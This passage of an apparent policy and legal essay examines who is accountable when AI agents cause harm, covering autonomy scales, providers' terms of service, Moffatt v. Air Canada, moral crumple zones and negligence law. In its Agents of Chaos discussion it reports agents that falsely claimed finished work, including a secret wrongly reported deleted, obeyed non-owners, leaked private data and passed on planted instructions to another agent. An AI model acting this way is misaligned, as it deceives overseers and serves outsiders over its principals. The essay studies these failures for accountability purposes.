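A company also can't choose how much accountability it owes to outsiders. The law sets its duties to someone living near a well, whatever level the company has assigned to its software. Keeping a human formally in charge can also be unfair to that human. The engineers in the example have to review about 20,000 reports a year, which is presumably why they wanted the agent's help. If they have no time to check its advice properly, an A2 rating would put the blame on them for a mistake they had little chance of catching. Feng and colleagues raise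 a similar worry about approvers who click "yes" without looking.

### A scale designed to allocate liability

Before Feng and colleagues published their scale, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) proposed an "autonomy scale" in *Levels of Autonomy* to structure legal discussion of who should pay when an agent causes harm. The think tank Interface published a fuller version as a policy brief, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). Both draw on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which moves some liability away from the person in the vehicle when the vehicle drives itself.

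They start from the premise that agents make an ordinary negligence claim harder to prove. The victim may not know that an agent was involved. Several companies may have contributed to the agent, so the victim can't easily tell which was careless. And if the agent's behavior was unpredictable, it is hard to show that more care would have prevented the harm.

Interface therefore proposes classifying agents by how general they are, who decides when and how they act, and what tools and environments they can reach. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels. As users lose control, liability would move to "developers", which includes anyone who builds the underlying model, supplies the software around it or otherwise shapes what the agent can do. Interface suggests that the law will often have to hold developers jointly responsible, so that the victim doesn't have to work out which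 one made the mistake.

Interface gives several reasons for tying liability to autonomy:

- Knowing what a user could see and change at each level helps a court decide how much care to expect of them.
- Developers would have a reason to build better controls. If level 5 agents brought more liability, a company might prefer a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money.
- The levels could help lawmakers decide where strict liability makes sense. Interface thinks it unlikely to suit levels 1 to 3, possible at level 4 if the built-in checks are weak, and more plausible at level 5.

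But Interface is inconsistent about level 3. In the summary, responsibility begins to move toward developers at levels 3 and 4. In the main text, users of level 3 agents are still "in charge", and liability moves away from them only at levels 4 and 5. The inconsistency matters because users and developers share control in the middle of the scale, so each can most plausibly blame the other there.

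Interface acknowledges other weaknesses. Self-driving cars do a narrower job than general agents, and their dangers are more obvious. The UK law was also too new in 2025 for there to be evidence that its approach works. British regulators have to authorize a self-driving vehicle before anyone can use it on the road, but nobody authorizes agents. Users therefore need to take more care in choosing an agent, and developers need to tell them more about it. Researchers also lack a good way to measure an agent's level. Some scholars worry that stricter liability would deter smaller companies, although Interface finds little conclusive evidence either way.

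The most serious problem is moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, a user could escape blame by choosing the agent that was hardest to control. Interface therefore argues that users should keep a duty to take care in deciding whether to deploy an agent and in overseeing it, so that neither side fully escapes responsibility.

That answer seems right, but it makes the autonomy level much less important. A court would have to ask who chose the agent, what they knew about it, and which safeguards they had switched off. It could reach different answers for two users of the same level 5 agent. Soder and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and present the scale as a way to organize the discussion, which is more defensible than using it as a rule for assigning liability by level.

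### What agents on the market look like

The proposals assume that an agent has an autonomy level, a developer and a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how well this fits real products. It covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. All 30 are widely used or otherwise significant, and can pursue broad goals, use tools and handle many kinds of task. Twelve are chat applications, five work mainly through a browser or on the user's device, and thirteen automate workflows for businesses.

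They tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each agent, or 1,350 in total, from documents, websites and demos available by the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 fields, and the gaps were worst for safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. They didn't test the agents' behavior, so their autonomy grades are expert readings of how the companies describe their products.

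The grades use the five user roles, and few products fit just one of them. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they do some work and then wait for the next message. Browser agents are at levels 4 and 5. While an employee is designing a business agent, the software acts as an assistant at level 1 or 2. Once the agent is running, it often operates at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email may be enough to start it.

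Staufer and colleagues place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4. They also warn that people may not realize when an ordinary request in a chat window will lead to consequential action on the web. If users don't know which level they are working at, we can hardly expect them to adjust how carefully they supervise.

Feng and colleagues treat an emergency off switch as essential at level 5, the top level, but some products may not have one. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented way to stop four agents that act autonomously, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx. The companies may have provided an off switch without documenting it, but that would be little help to users who can't find it.

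The Index also shows that several companies can share control of one agent. Most of the products run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Another company often builds the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and a customer then configures and deploys the agent. HubSpot, for example, can't foresee every way customers will use Breeze, and those customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that responsibility can become so diffuse that no single party clearly bears it. Fewer companies share control of ChatGPT Agent, since OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it.

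An agent can operate at level 5 because its developer designed it that way or because a customer set it up that way, which complicates any plan to move liability away from the user at the top of the scale. Perplexity's Comet browser and a deployed Breeze agent can both operate at this level. Perplexity built Comet to carry on without asking once someone gives it a task. Breeze asks for approval by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and works without approval. The user has little control while either agent is working, but the Breeze customer chose that arrangement. A rule based on the level alone would treat both cases the same.

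### What users agree to

Companies' terms of service already allocate responsibility. Anthropic defines "Actions" in its consumer terms as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software, processing data and interacting with other systems. Under these terms, the user is responsible for everything they submit and for "all Actions". Anthropic also warns, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, that Actions may contain errors or differ from what the user intended.

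The word "all" covers a file that Claude deleted while pursuing a larger goal as well as one it renamed on explicit instructions. So the more an agent does by itself, the more the user is responsible for under the contract. Interface proposes the opposite, that the user's share of responsibility should shrink as the agent becomes more independent.

OpenAI uses different wording. A clause from May 2026, reproduced by ConductAtlas, makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take using Apps, which connect ChatGPT to other services. A user could argue that an action the agent took unprompted was not theirs. OpenAI would probably reply that using the agent at all was the user's action. The clause doesn't specify which of the agent's actions count as the user's, and an autonomy scale might help settle that.

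OpenAI's *Service Terms* require people who build custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, to make sure that any outside service they connect to a GPT complies with the company's rules for app developers. OpenAI calls such a service an "Action", whereas in Anthropic's terms an action is something the agent does.

In the version ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, OpenAI's business terms also cap its total liability, as far as the law allows, at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. If a firm paid $3,000 over the year and an agent's mistake cost it $200,000, it could recover at most $3,000 under this clause, whether an employee approved every step or nobody supervised the agent.

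OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, according to another clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. Liability therefore varies with how finished the product is rather than with its autonomy. A beta feature that only drafts emails falls under the exclusion, while a finished agent that sends them without asking falls under the ordinary cap.

Google's consumer terms are similar. The Loyal Agents project compared the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and an xAI product, and classed all four as "implicit risk allocation". For Gemini, it found that Google offers the service "as is", caps its liability and warns people about relying on it for professional advice. Paying for a consumer subscription made no material difference with any of the four companies. OpenAI's business agreement, unlike its consumer terms, expressly states that no agency relationship exists. In law, an agent is someone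 who can act for another person and owes them duties such as loyalty.

These clauses allocate responsibility by whether the customer is a business, how much the customer has paid, and whether the product is in beta. None of them depends on the agent's autonomy level. A ChatGPT user who goes from asking questions to letting it act on websites may move up three autonomy levels while the other three factors stay the same.

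The companies have a reasonable case for some of this. The user picks the task and decides which accounts to connect, and a provider can't know whether a particular file is irreplaceable. A modest subscription fee also can't cover every possible business loss. These arguments are strongest when the user gave a careless instruction or ignored a warning, and much weaker when the cause was a flaw in the model that the user couldn't have found and the developer might have.

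The terms also can't bind people who didn't agree to them. A user's acceptance of responsibility for "all Actions" may affect whether the user or the company ends up paying, but if the agent damages a stranger's website, the stranger keeps any right to sue either of them. Consumer protection law may prevent a company from enforcing some of these clauses.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when the injured person is outside the contract between a developer and a deployer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow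 applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

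The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

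Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so Rivers decided the case without knowing how it worked or how autonomous it was. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to deal with customers, and that was enough to make it responsible for the chatbot's accuracy.

The case also shows that a scale that shifts liability between users and developers would have to account for deployers. Moffatt was the user, in the sense that he typed the request, but he was also the victim. Air Canada was the deployer. It did not make the request and, as far as the decision shows, did not train the model.

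A single small-claims decision is limited evidence. It doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave bad information, not an agent that acted on it. Rivers also didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from the software's supplier. But his answer to the argument that a machine is responsible for itself would apply just as well to a more autonomous system, and California has since barred a similar defense by statute.

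## Where a system's tier and the accountable party come apart

Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot because it had made the chatbot available to customers, a fact that no autonomy level includes. Levels and tiers also leave out other facts that matter to accountability, such as what an agent had permission to do, what happened when it failed, whether its supervisor was able to supervise it, and which of several companies controlled the part that failed. Whoever assigns the level also often has something to gain from the result.

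### Ability and permission

After an accident, an agent's permissions usually matter more than its capabilities. If a firm gives an agent the password to its payroll system and the agent empties the account, the agent's skill helps explain how it did so, but not why it had access.

ExxonMobil could change its drilling-data agent's permissions without reassessing the agent's capability. According to Zheng and colleagues, the company could run the agent at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, instead of A3. Suppose a manager raised it from A2 to A3 and it corrupted a database the next day. Its capability rating would not have changed, so investigators would naturally start with the manager's decision.

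The rating can still count against the manager. Someone who knew what the agent could do has less excuse for giving it broad access.

### The design and the moment of failure

An autonomy level describes how a designer expects people and an agent to share the work, but the agent may behave differently. The best evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents its own virtual computer, an email account, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

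Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure and some attacks the agents resisted. Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners. Some disclosed private information, and some reported finishing work they hadn't finished.

Shapira and colleagues describe the agents' autonomy using a scale by Mirsky that runs from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can do well-defined subtasks alone. An L3 agent can also recognize when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in the study could install software and rewrite their own instructions, which are actions suited to L4, but they had only an L2 understanding of their limits, so no single level describes them well.

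They were also less independent than their setup allowed. The software let them schedule their own work, but they rarely did so and usually waited for detailed instructions. Bugs in the scheduling features may explain part of this.

The mismatch between action and understanding is a particular problem for approval steps, because an agent at the approver level won't ask for help or permission if it can't recognize when it needs them.

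In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to delete a message containing a secret. The agent warned her that disabling the owner's email setup was a drastic step, and did so after she confirmed the request. It then reported that the secret was gone, though the message was still in the mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues consider five candidates for blame:

- the person who made the request
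- the agent
- the owner, who hadn't set access controls
- the developers of the agent software, who gave it unrestricted use of the computer
- the company that trained the model

They don't choose among them, and they write that agents' behavior can lead to outcomes "for which no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility". That seems too strong for this incident. Outside an experiment, someone who insisted on wiping another person's email setup would deserve much of the blame. Deciding what the others owe the owner is harder.

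The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for them. The agent software was also at an early stage, and the agents had much broader permissions than a careful business would grant.

### A supervisor with 72 seconds

An autonomy level can put a person in charge who has little chance of preventing a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person acting as a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system over which they had limited control fails, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

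One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

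French investigators described the pilots' mistakes as well as problems with training and with the plane's feedback to the crew. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognized the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish accepts that the pilots could have saved the plane, but argues that automation lets people's skills and attention decline, then requires them to take over in an emergency. US aviation rules nonetheless make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. She writes, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly."

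Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish discusses a handful of famous accidents and mostly their coverage in the American media, so her work shows how operators can come to be blamed, but not how often they are.

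The same thing could happen with an AI agent. In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent works at the approver level, and a clerk must approve each payment. One company trained the model, and a software firm built the agent and the approval screen. The agent sends the clerk 400 requests in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she never takes a break.

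One afternoon she approves a $2 million payment to a supplier. A fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number with his own, and the wholesaler can't get the money back. The screen showed the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the account number had changed the day before.

Nearly everyone involved is responsible in Hart's causal sense. The fraudster changed the number, the agent proposed the payment, and the clerk approved it. The software firm designed the screen, and the wholesaler set the workload.

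Role-responsibility is more informative. The clerk's job was to check payments, and the wholesaler's was to give her a workload that one person could handle. If it takes ten minutes to call a supplier and confirm an account number, she could check only 48 payments in an eight-hour day. The software firm's role depends partly on what it promised. If the firm sold the screen as protection against fraud, it should have shown the change.

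The clerk has capacity in Hart's sense and the agent, on the usual view, does not. What the clerk lacked was time and information.

Legally, the wholesaler would probably bear the loss first, because it still owes the supplier. It could try to recover the money from the software firm, but a contract like OpenAI's might cap the claim at a year's fees. The clerk deserves little moral blame for missing something the screen didn't show her.

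The wholesaler could have predicted trouble with simple arithmetic. The clerk handles 400 requests a day, or 100,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one request in a thousand is wrong and she catches 99% of those, she would be doing her job very well but would still approve one bad payment a year on average.

Now suppose the agent sends only 40 requests a day. The clerk has 12 minutes for each, which is enough time to call the supplier. If her instructions tell her to call and she doesn't, she is much more to blame.

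Better information could also change the judgment, even at 400 requests a day. Suppose the screen flags 20 payments a day for changed account numbers. Calling about those would take 200 minutes and leave 44 seconds for each of the other 380. That would be a hard day's work, but the clerk would have a weak excuse for ignoring a flag on a $2 million payment.

If the screen wrongly stated that someone had verified the account, however, even 12 minutes might not help her, and the software firm would look most at fault. Elish describes a problem of this kind in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

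Responsibility also depends on who chose the approver level, even though the agent's level is the same in each case. If the software firm offered no other setting, it decided that one click could release $2 million. If the wholesaler's finance director switched off a default that required a second approval for large payments, the director's decision becomes central, and the wholesaler has a weaker complaint against the software firm. If the clerk switched off that default herself, against instructions, much of the blame returns to her.

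### Several firms, one agent

An autonomy level describes an agent as a whole, even though several companies may have built and configured it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a similar example of a self-driving car. The software speeds up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip poorly on wet surfaces. Neither the acceleration nor the tires would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. The car's level of automation doesn't separate the developer's contribution from the owner's.

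Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many contributors the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to tell how much each had contributed.

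Responsibility is harder to trace when agents interact. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent stored instructions that an outsider had planted, then shared them with another agent without being asked. If the second agent had harmed someone, an investigator looking only at that agent and its owner would have missed the source of the instructions.

Kiener argues that everyone who contributes to such a harm can owe an explanation, however small their part, though some may have a stronger obligation than others. This rule is sensible for explanations, since many people can give one. It helps less in deciding who pays the $2 million, because a court has to divide the bill or make one party pay all of it.

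### Who picks the level

The party that classifies a system may have money at stake. Under a developer's safety framework, a higher tier means more expensive safeguards. Under Interface's proposal, a more autonomous agent would expose its developer to more liability. A software firm could respond by adding an approval button that customers have no time to use properly and calling its agent level 4 instead of level 5. That classification might fit the definition and still shift the blame to the customer's staff.

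Companies can also benefit from making a product sound more independent than it is. Some do this while telling users that they remain responsible, as Tesla did when it promoted the autonomy of its steering software.

ExxonMobil classifies its own agents. Zheng and colleagues want the criteria to be clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusions, but they leave studying how much reviewers' judgments vary to future work. A company has a strong reason to be careful when a bad classification could ruin its own data or equipment, but a weaker one when the losses would fall on outsiders.

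An independent certifier would help, but what it certifies also matters. Under the US standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The certificate covers the software but not how well the pilot and the software work together. If the pilot gets that time and the handover still goes badly, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot is left to blame.

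### Could nobody be responsible?

The cases so far have too many candidates for blame, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that some machines leave no one to blame. It starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they can't control. An operator who uses a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for what it does. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Both rules assume that someone can predict how the machine ought to behave.

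A machine that keeps learning while people use it breaks this assumption, because it changes the rules by which it acts. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and couldn't simply remove such errors, because the elevator learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

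Matthias also anticipated the problem of the overworked supervisor. He discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every diagnosis would make the system pointless, because nobody would need it if a pathologist were available. Similarly, a wholesaler with enough staff to check 400 payments a day might not have bought the agent.

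The most direct reply is that people chose to use the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and decided to drive. Similarly, people who use self-driving cars know that the cars can hit cyclists. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) also argues that people still exercise control when they start the machine.

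This reply works well for the wholesaler, which could easily foresee that its agent might pay the wrong account. It works less well for surprising harms, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether there is a gap then depends largely on how specific the foresight must be. If foreseeing that "something might go wrong" were enough, people would be responsible for almost everything their machines did.

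The reply also applies to those who chose the system, who may not be the ones supervising it. The epileptic driver decided to drive, but the clerk may have had no say in whether her employer bought the agent. If responsibility comes from choosing to deploy a system, the finance director is more plausibly responsible than the clerk.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) extends responsibility to developers. It builds on the idea that an AI often acts jointly with people, who have a managerial role. Developers design and supervise their agents, so they can share responsibility with users.

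Kiener goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers and users of an AI system may all have to answer for an accident.

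Matthias could object that this answers a different question. He was asking whom we can justly hold responsible, including legally, and an explanation doesn't compensate anyone. But if accountability means a duty to explain and answer for an outcome, Kiener's argument leaves a much smaller gap. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. That sounds more like a problem of making powerful companies answer for failures than of finding someone responsible.

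### The case for settling roles in advance

Tiers can still help with accountability, because they prompt a company to decide who does what before anything goes wrong. After an accident, people have an obvious reason to understate their role, and investigators can compare their accounts with the written tier.

ExxonMobil supports its levels with records that should help it establish who requested a repair. Its drilling-data system passes the user's identity to the tools that make the repairs, and it keeps logs that nobody can alter. Shapira and colleagues are more pessimistic about agents, but they also want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures it won't prevent.

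The wholesaler could have done this for its payment agent by recording the approver level, a limit of 40 requests a day and a warning for changed account numbers, and having the finance director sign the record. After the loss, anyone could have seen that the clerk was handling ten times the limit, and who was supposed to enforce it. If the wholesaler had recorded only that the clerk approves every payment, it could have used the record to blame her.

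## How a voluntary standard can count in a negligence case

A developer's safety framework records who was supposed to do what, so it can become evidence in court even if no statute mentions it. In American law, a claimant might use the framework to show what careful developers do, that the developer took on a task, that it foresaw the danger, or that the framework misled someone. How the claimant uses it affects whether following the framework protects the developer and whether departing from it is enough to lose the case.

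### Custom, and two tugs without working radios

Lawyers call an industry's usual practice its custom. The best-known American case on the limits of custom concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The evening forecast had predicted stronger winds, but neither crew heard it because the only radios aboard were private sets that didn't work. Four other tows had already taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning.

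In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held tugs liable because their owner hadn't supplied them with radios, even though only one company in the trade did so. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts make the final decision. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of barges had no other way to learn of some dangers.

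The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, takes the same approach in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that courts often consult. Under the Restatement, following custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that adds risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

Some defendants get more protection. In a California case about infected blood, Perley (1993) applied a professional standard, which requires a blood bank to take the care that other blood banks ordinarily take. If courts treated AI developers this way, a developer could defend itself by proving that its competitors left out the same safeguard.

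A safety framework is also hard to use as evidence of custom, because it describes what one company plans to do rather than what companies commonly do. A claimant would need to show that other developers use the safeguard described in the framework.

### Taking on a task

The common law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger, but people who take on the job must do it carefully. Section 324A of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* extends this rule to third parties. Justice Werdegar (1998), in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.*, breaks it into five requirements:

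- The defendant undertook to provide a service to someone.
- It should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect other people.
- It did not take reasonable care.
- Its failure physically harmed one of those people.
- The carelessness increased the risk, or the defendant had taken over a duty that the recipient owed the injured person, or somebody relied on the service.

The claimants in *Artiglio* sued Dow Chemical over silicone breast implants made by its subsidiary Dow Corning. Dow Chemical had never made the implants itself, but it had researched silicone toxicity for Dow Corning. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because harm to implant patients was not foreseeable when it did the research. Werdegar also stressed that a defendant must have taken on the specific task in dispute, and that doing something voluntarily in the past creates no duty to do it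 forever.

A developer that carries out a promised safeguard with reasonable care has a good defense against this kind of claim, even if the safeguard fails. A claimant who shows that the developer broke its promise must still prove the other requirements. The last requirement is hard to meet if nobody outside the company relied on the promise.

### The blood bank association

A body that only writes standards can also be liable, at least in some states. William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and contracted HIV from a transfusion. No direct test for the virus was available, but blood banks could have tested for hepatitis B antibodies, which were common among people at risk of AIDS. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which set the standards for voluntary blood banks, had declined to recommend the test.

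In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict that found the association (AABB) 30% liable for $1.35 million in damages, a share of $405,000, even though it never handled the blood. Justice Pollock (1996) reasoned that the AABB had sought responsibility for the safety of the blood supply and had invited hospitals and patients to rely on it. The AABB inspected and accredited its members, and the state accepted the AABB's inspection reports in place of its own. The executive director of the bank that supplied Snyder's blood called the standards "basically the Bible of the blood center" and testified that the bank would have used a test if the AABB had recommended one.

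The association objected that liability would punish it for taking the wrong side of a scientific debate, and would discourage open discussion. The court thought the danger to patients outweighed this concern. Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, would have made the association liable only if it had acted in bad faith, because its work resembled a government regulator's.

The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for the same association in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), where a child had contracted HIV from blood transfused in December 1984. The court asked whether the association could have foreseen that the precautions it rejected would make blood safer, and found the evidence divided. One expert estimated that the hepatitis test might have prevented 21% of cases, but some feared that people at risk would give blood just to get tested. The claimant also had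 no evidence that any of the precautions would have excluded the infected donor.

According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), courts in New York and Louisiana followed *Snyder*, while California's approach depends so heavily on the facts that an association can't know in advance whether it owes a duty. Blood banks that followed the standards were often safer from liability than the body that wrote them. *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* cites numerous cases in which courts cleared banks once they showed compliance.

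The blood cases also show the limits of a claimant's use of the reasoning about the tugs. One company with radios was enough for Hand to call the others slack, but the five to ten blood banks that used substitute tests by December 1984 did not persuade the California court. Experts disagreed about whether those tests worked, whereas nobody doubted that a working radio would receive the forecast. A developer that omits a cheap, proven safeguard resembles the tug owner. If the safeguard is an experimental way of detecting hidden goals in a model, the developer can say that experts still disagree about whether it works.

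Few organizations in AI have the AABB's power. METR compares safety policies but doesn't accredit developers, and Anthropic has no authority over the competitors it makes recommendations to. The kind of certifier for AI agents that Feng and colleagues propose would be more exposed to liability. The Californian court distinguished an earlier case in which a plumbing association had kept a manufacturer's pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. That association had certified a product carelessly, which is easier to condemn than a disputed judgment about what a standard should require.

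### What the developer knew

A claimant can also use a framework to prove that the developer foresaw the danger. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal fault in AI systems, notes that courts already accept companies' internal safety reports and risk analyses for this purpose. It adds that the law requires more care from people with superior knowledge. A published "High" rating is convenient evidence because the claimant doesn't have to obtain it from the company.

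A developer that keeps every promise in its framework still knows about the danger, but keeping those promises helps show that it responded sensibly. Knowing about a danger isn't negligent in itself. Drug companies, for example, know their products have side effects. A low rating doesn't fully protect a developer either. Pollock asked whether the AABB "knew, or should have known" about the risk, and a developer that tested its model carelessly would face the same question.

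The rating also proves only that the developer knew of a risk in general. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is a serious reply to a claim that the company should have warned someone about him, but it is weaker against a claim that a developer released a model without a safeguard, because that claim depends on evidence about users in general.

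### Statements that mislead

If a developer says it has installed a protection and it hasn't, its statement may be a misrepresentation. The claimant usually has to show that somebody reasonably relied on the statement, as Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot. That person doesn't always have to be the one who was injured. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical injuries to third parties if acting on that information foreseeably endangers them. If a hospital buys an AI system because of a false statement about its safeguards, an injured patient who never saw the statement may have a claim.

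A developer's best protection against a misrepresentation claim is to keep its framework's promises, because that makes its statements true. A broken promise is normally a misrepresentation only if the developer didn't intend to keep it at the time it was made. A description of safeguards already in place is much easier to prove false.

States can bring related claims. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under both common law and the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The test under consumer protection laws of this kind is generally whether a statement was likely to mislead people, so a state may not have to find an injured person who relied on it.

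### A claim against a developer

Suppose a developer rates a model High for cybersecurity and promises to filter dangerous requests, monitor accounts, and suspend any whose users seem to be planning an attack. The monitoring system is late, so the developer releases the model with only the filters. A criminal tricks the model into helping him take over the controls of a bottling plant. A boiler bursts and injures a worker who has never heard of the developer.

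The worker must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. California courts weigh several factors, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to it, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. The High rating helps her show that the harm was foreseeable. The developer would reply that it has no general duty to protect strangers from criminals.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. The company had banned her account the previous June. Some of the victims' complaints, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that company investigators recommended telling the police and that the global affairs team overruled them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting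 lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. The company denies that it had a duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The injured worker could avoid part of this dispute by basing the claim on the developer's decision to release the model rather than on a failure to report a customer.

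Next she must prove breach. If most competitors monitor accounts, that industry custom supports her case. The developer's own promise also suggests that monitoring was feasible and that its experts thought it worthwhile. American courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence but usually refuse to treat them as the legal standard, because a company may aim higher than the law requires. Claimants already use this kind of evidence against AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint over a drug overdose, which alleges that ChatGPT's advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics".

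A court might also weigh the burden of a precaution against the expected loss. On one common account, leaving out a precaution is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of the precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes involving AI agents, notes that scholars dispute this account. If monitoring costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion loss from 3% to 2%, it saves an expected $10 million, so leaving it out is negligent under the formula. If it cuts the chance only to 2.9%, it saves an expected $1 million, so leaving it out is not negligent under the formula. The High rating describes what the model can do, so the worker would need other evidence for these probabilities.

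She could also try the undertaking rule, but it fits her case badly. *Artiglio* requires the developer to have taken on the task, and it never started the monitoring. Oddly, the developer might be more exposed under this rule if it had run the monitoring carelessly than if it had never switched it on. Neither she nor her employer relied on the promise, which is also a problem for a misrepresentation claim.

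The worker could lose on causation even if the breach is obvious. In the tug case, the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening forecast. The worker needs comparable evidence that monitoring would have stopped this criminal. She has a strong case if he spent nine days planning the attack and the system would normally have suspended him within one day, but probably not if he needed only 40 minutes. Statistics alone may not be enough. A claimant ordinarily has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and a system that catches 21% of attackers falls well short of that. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have switched to another company's model.

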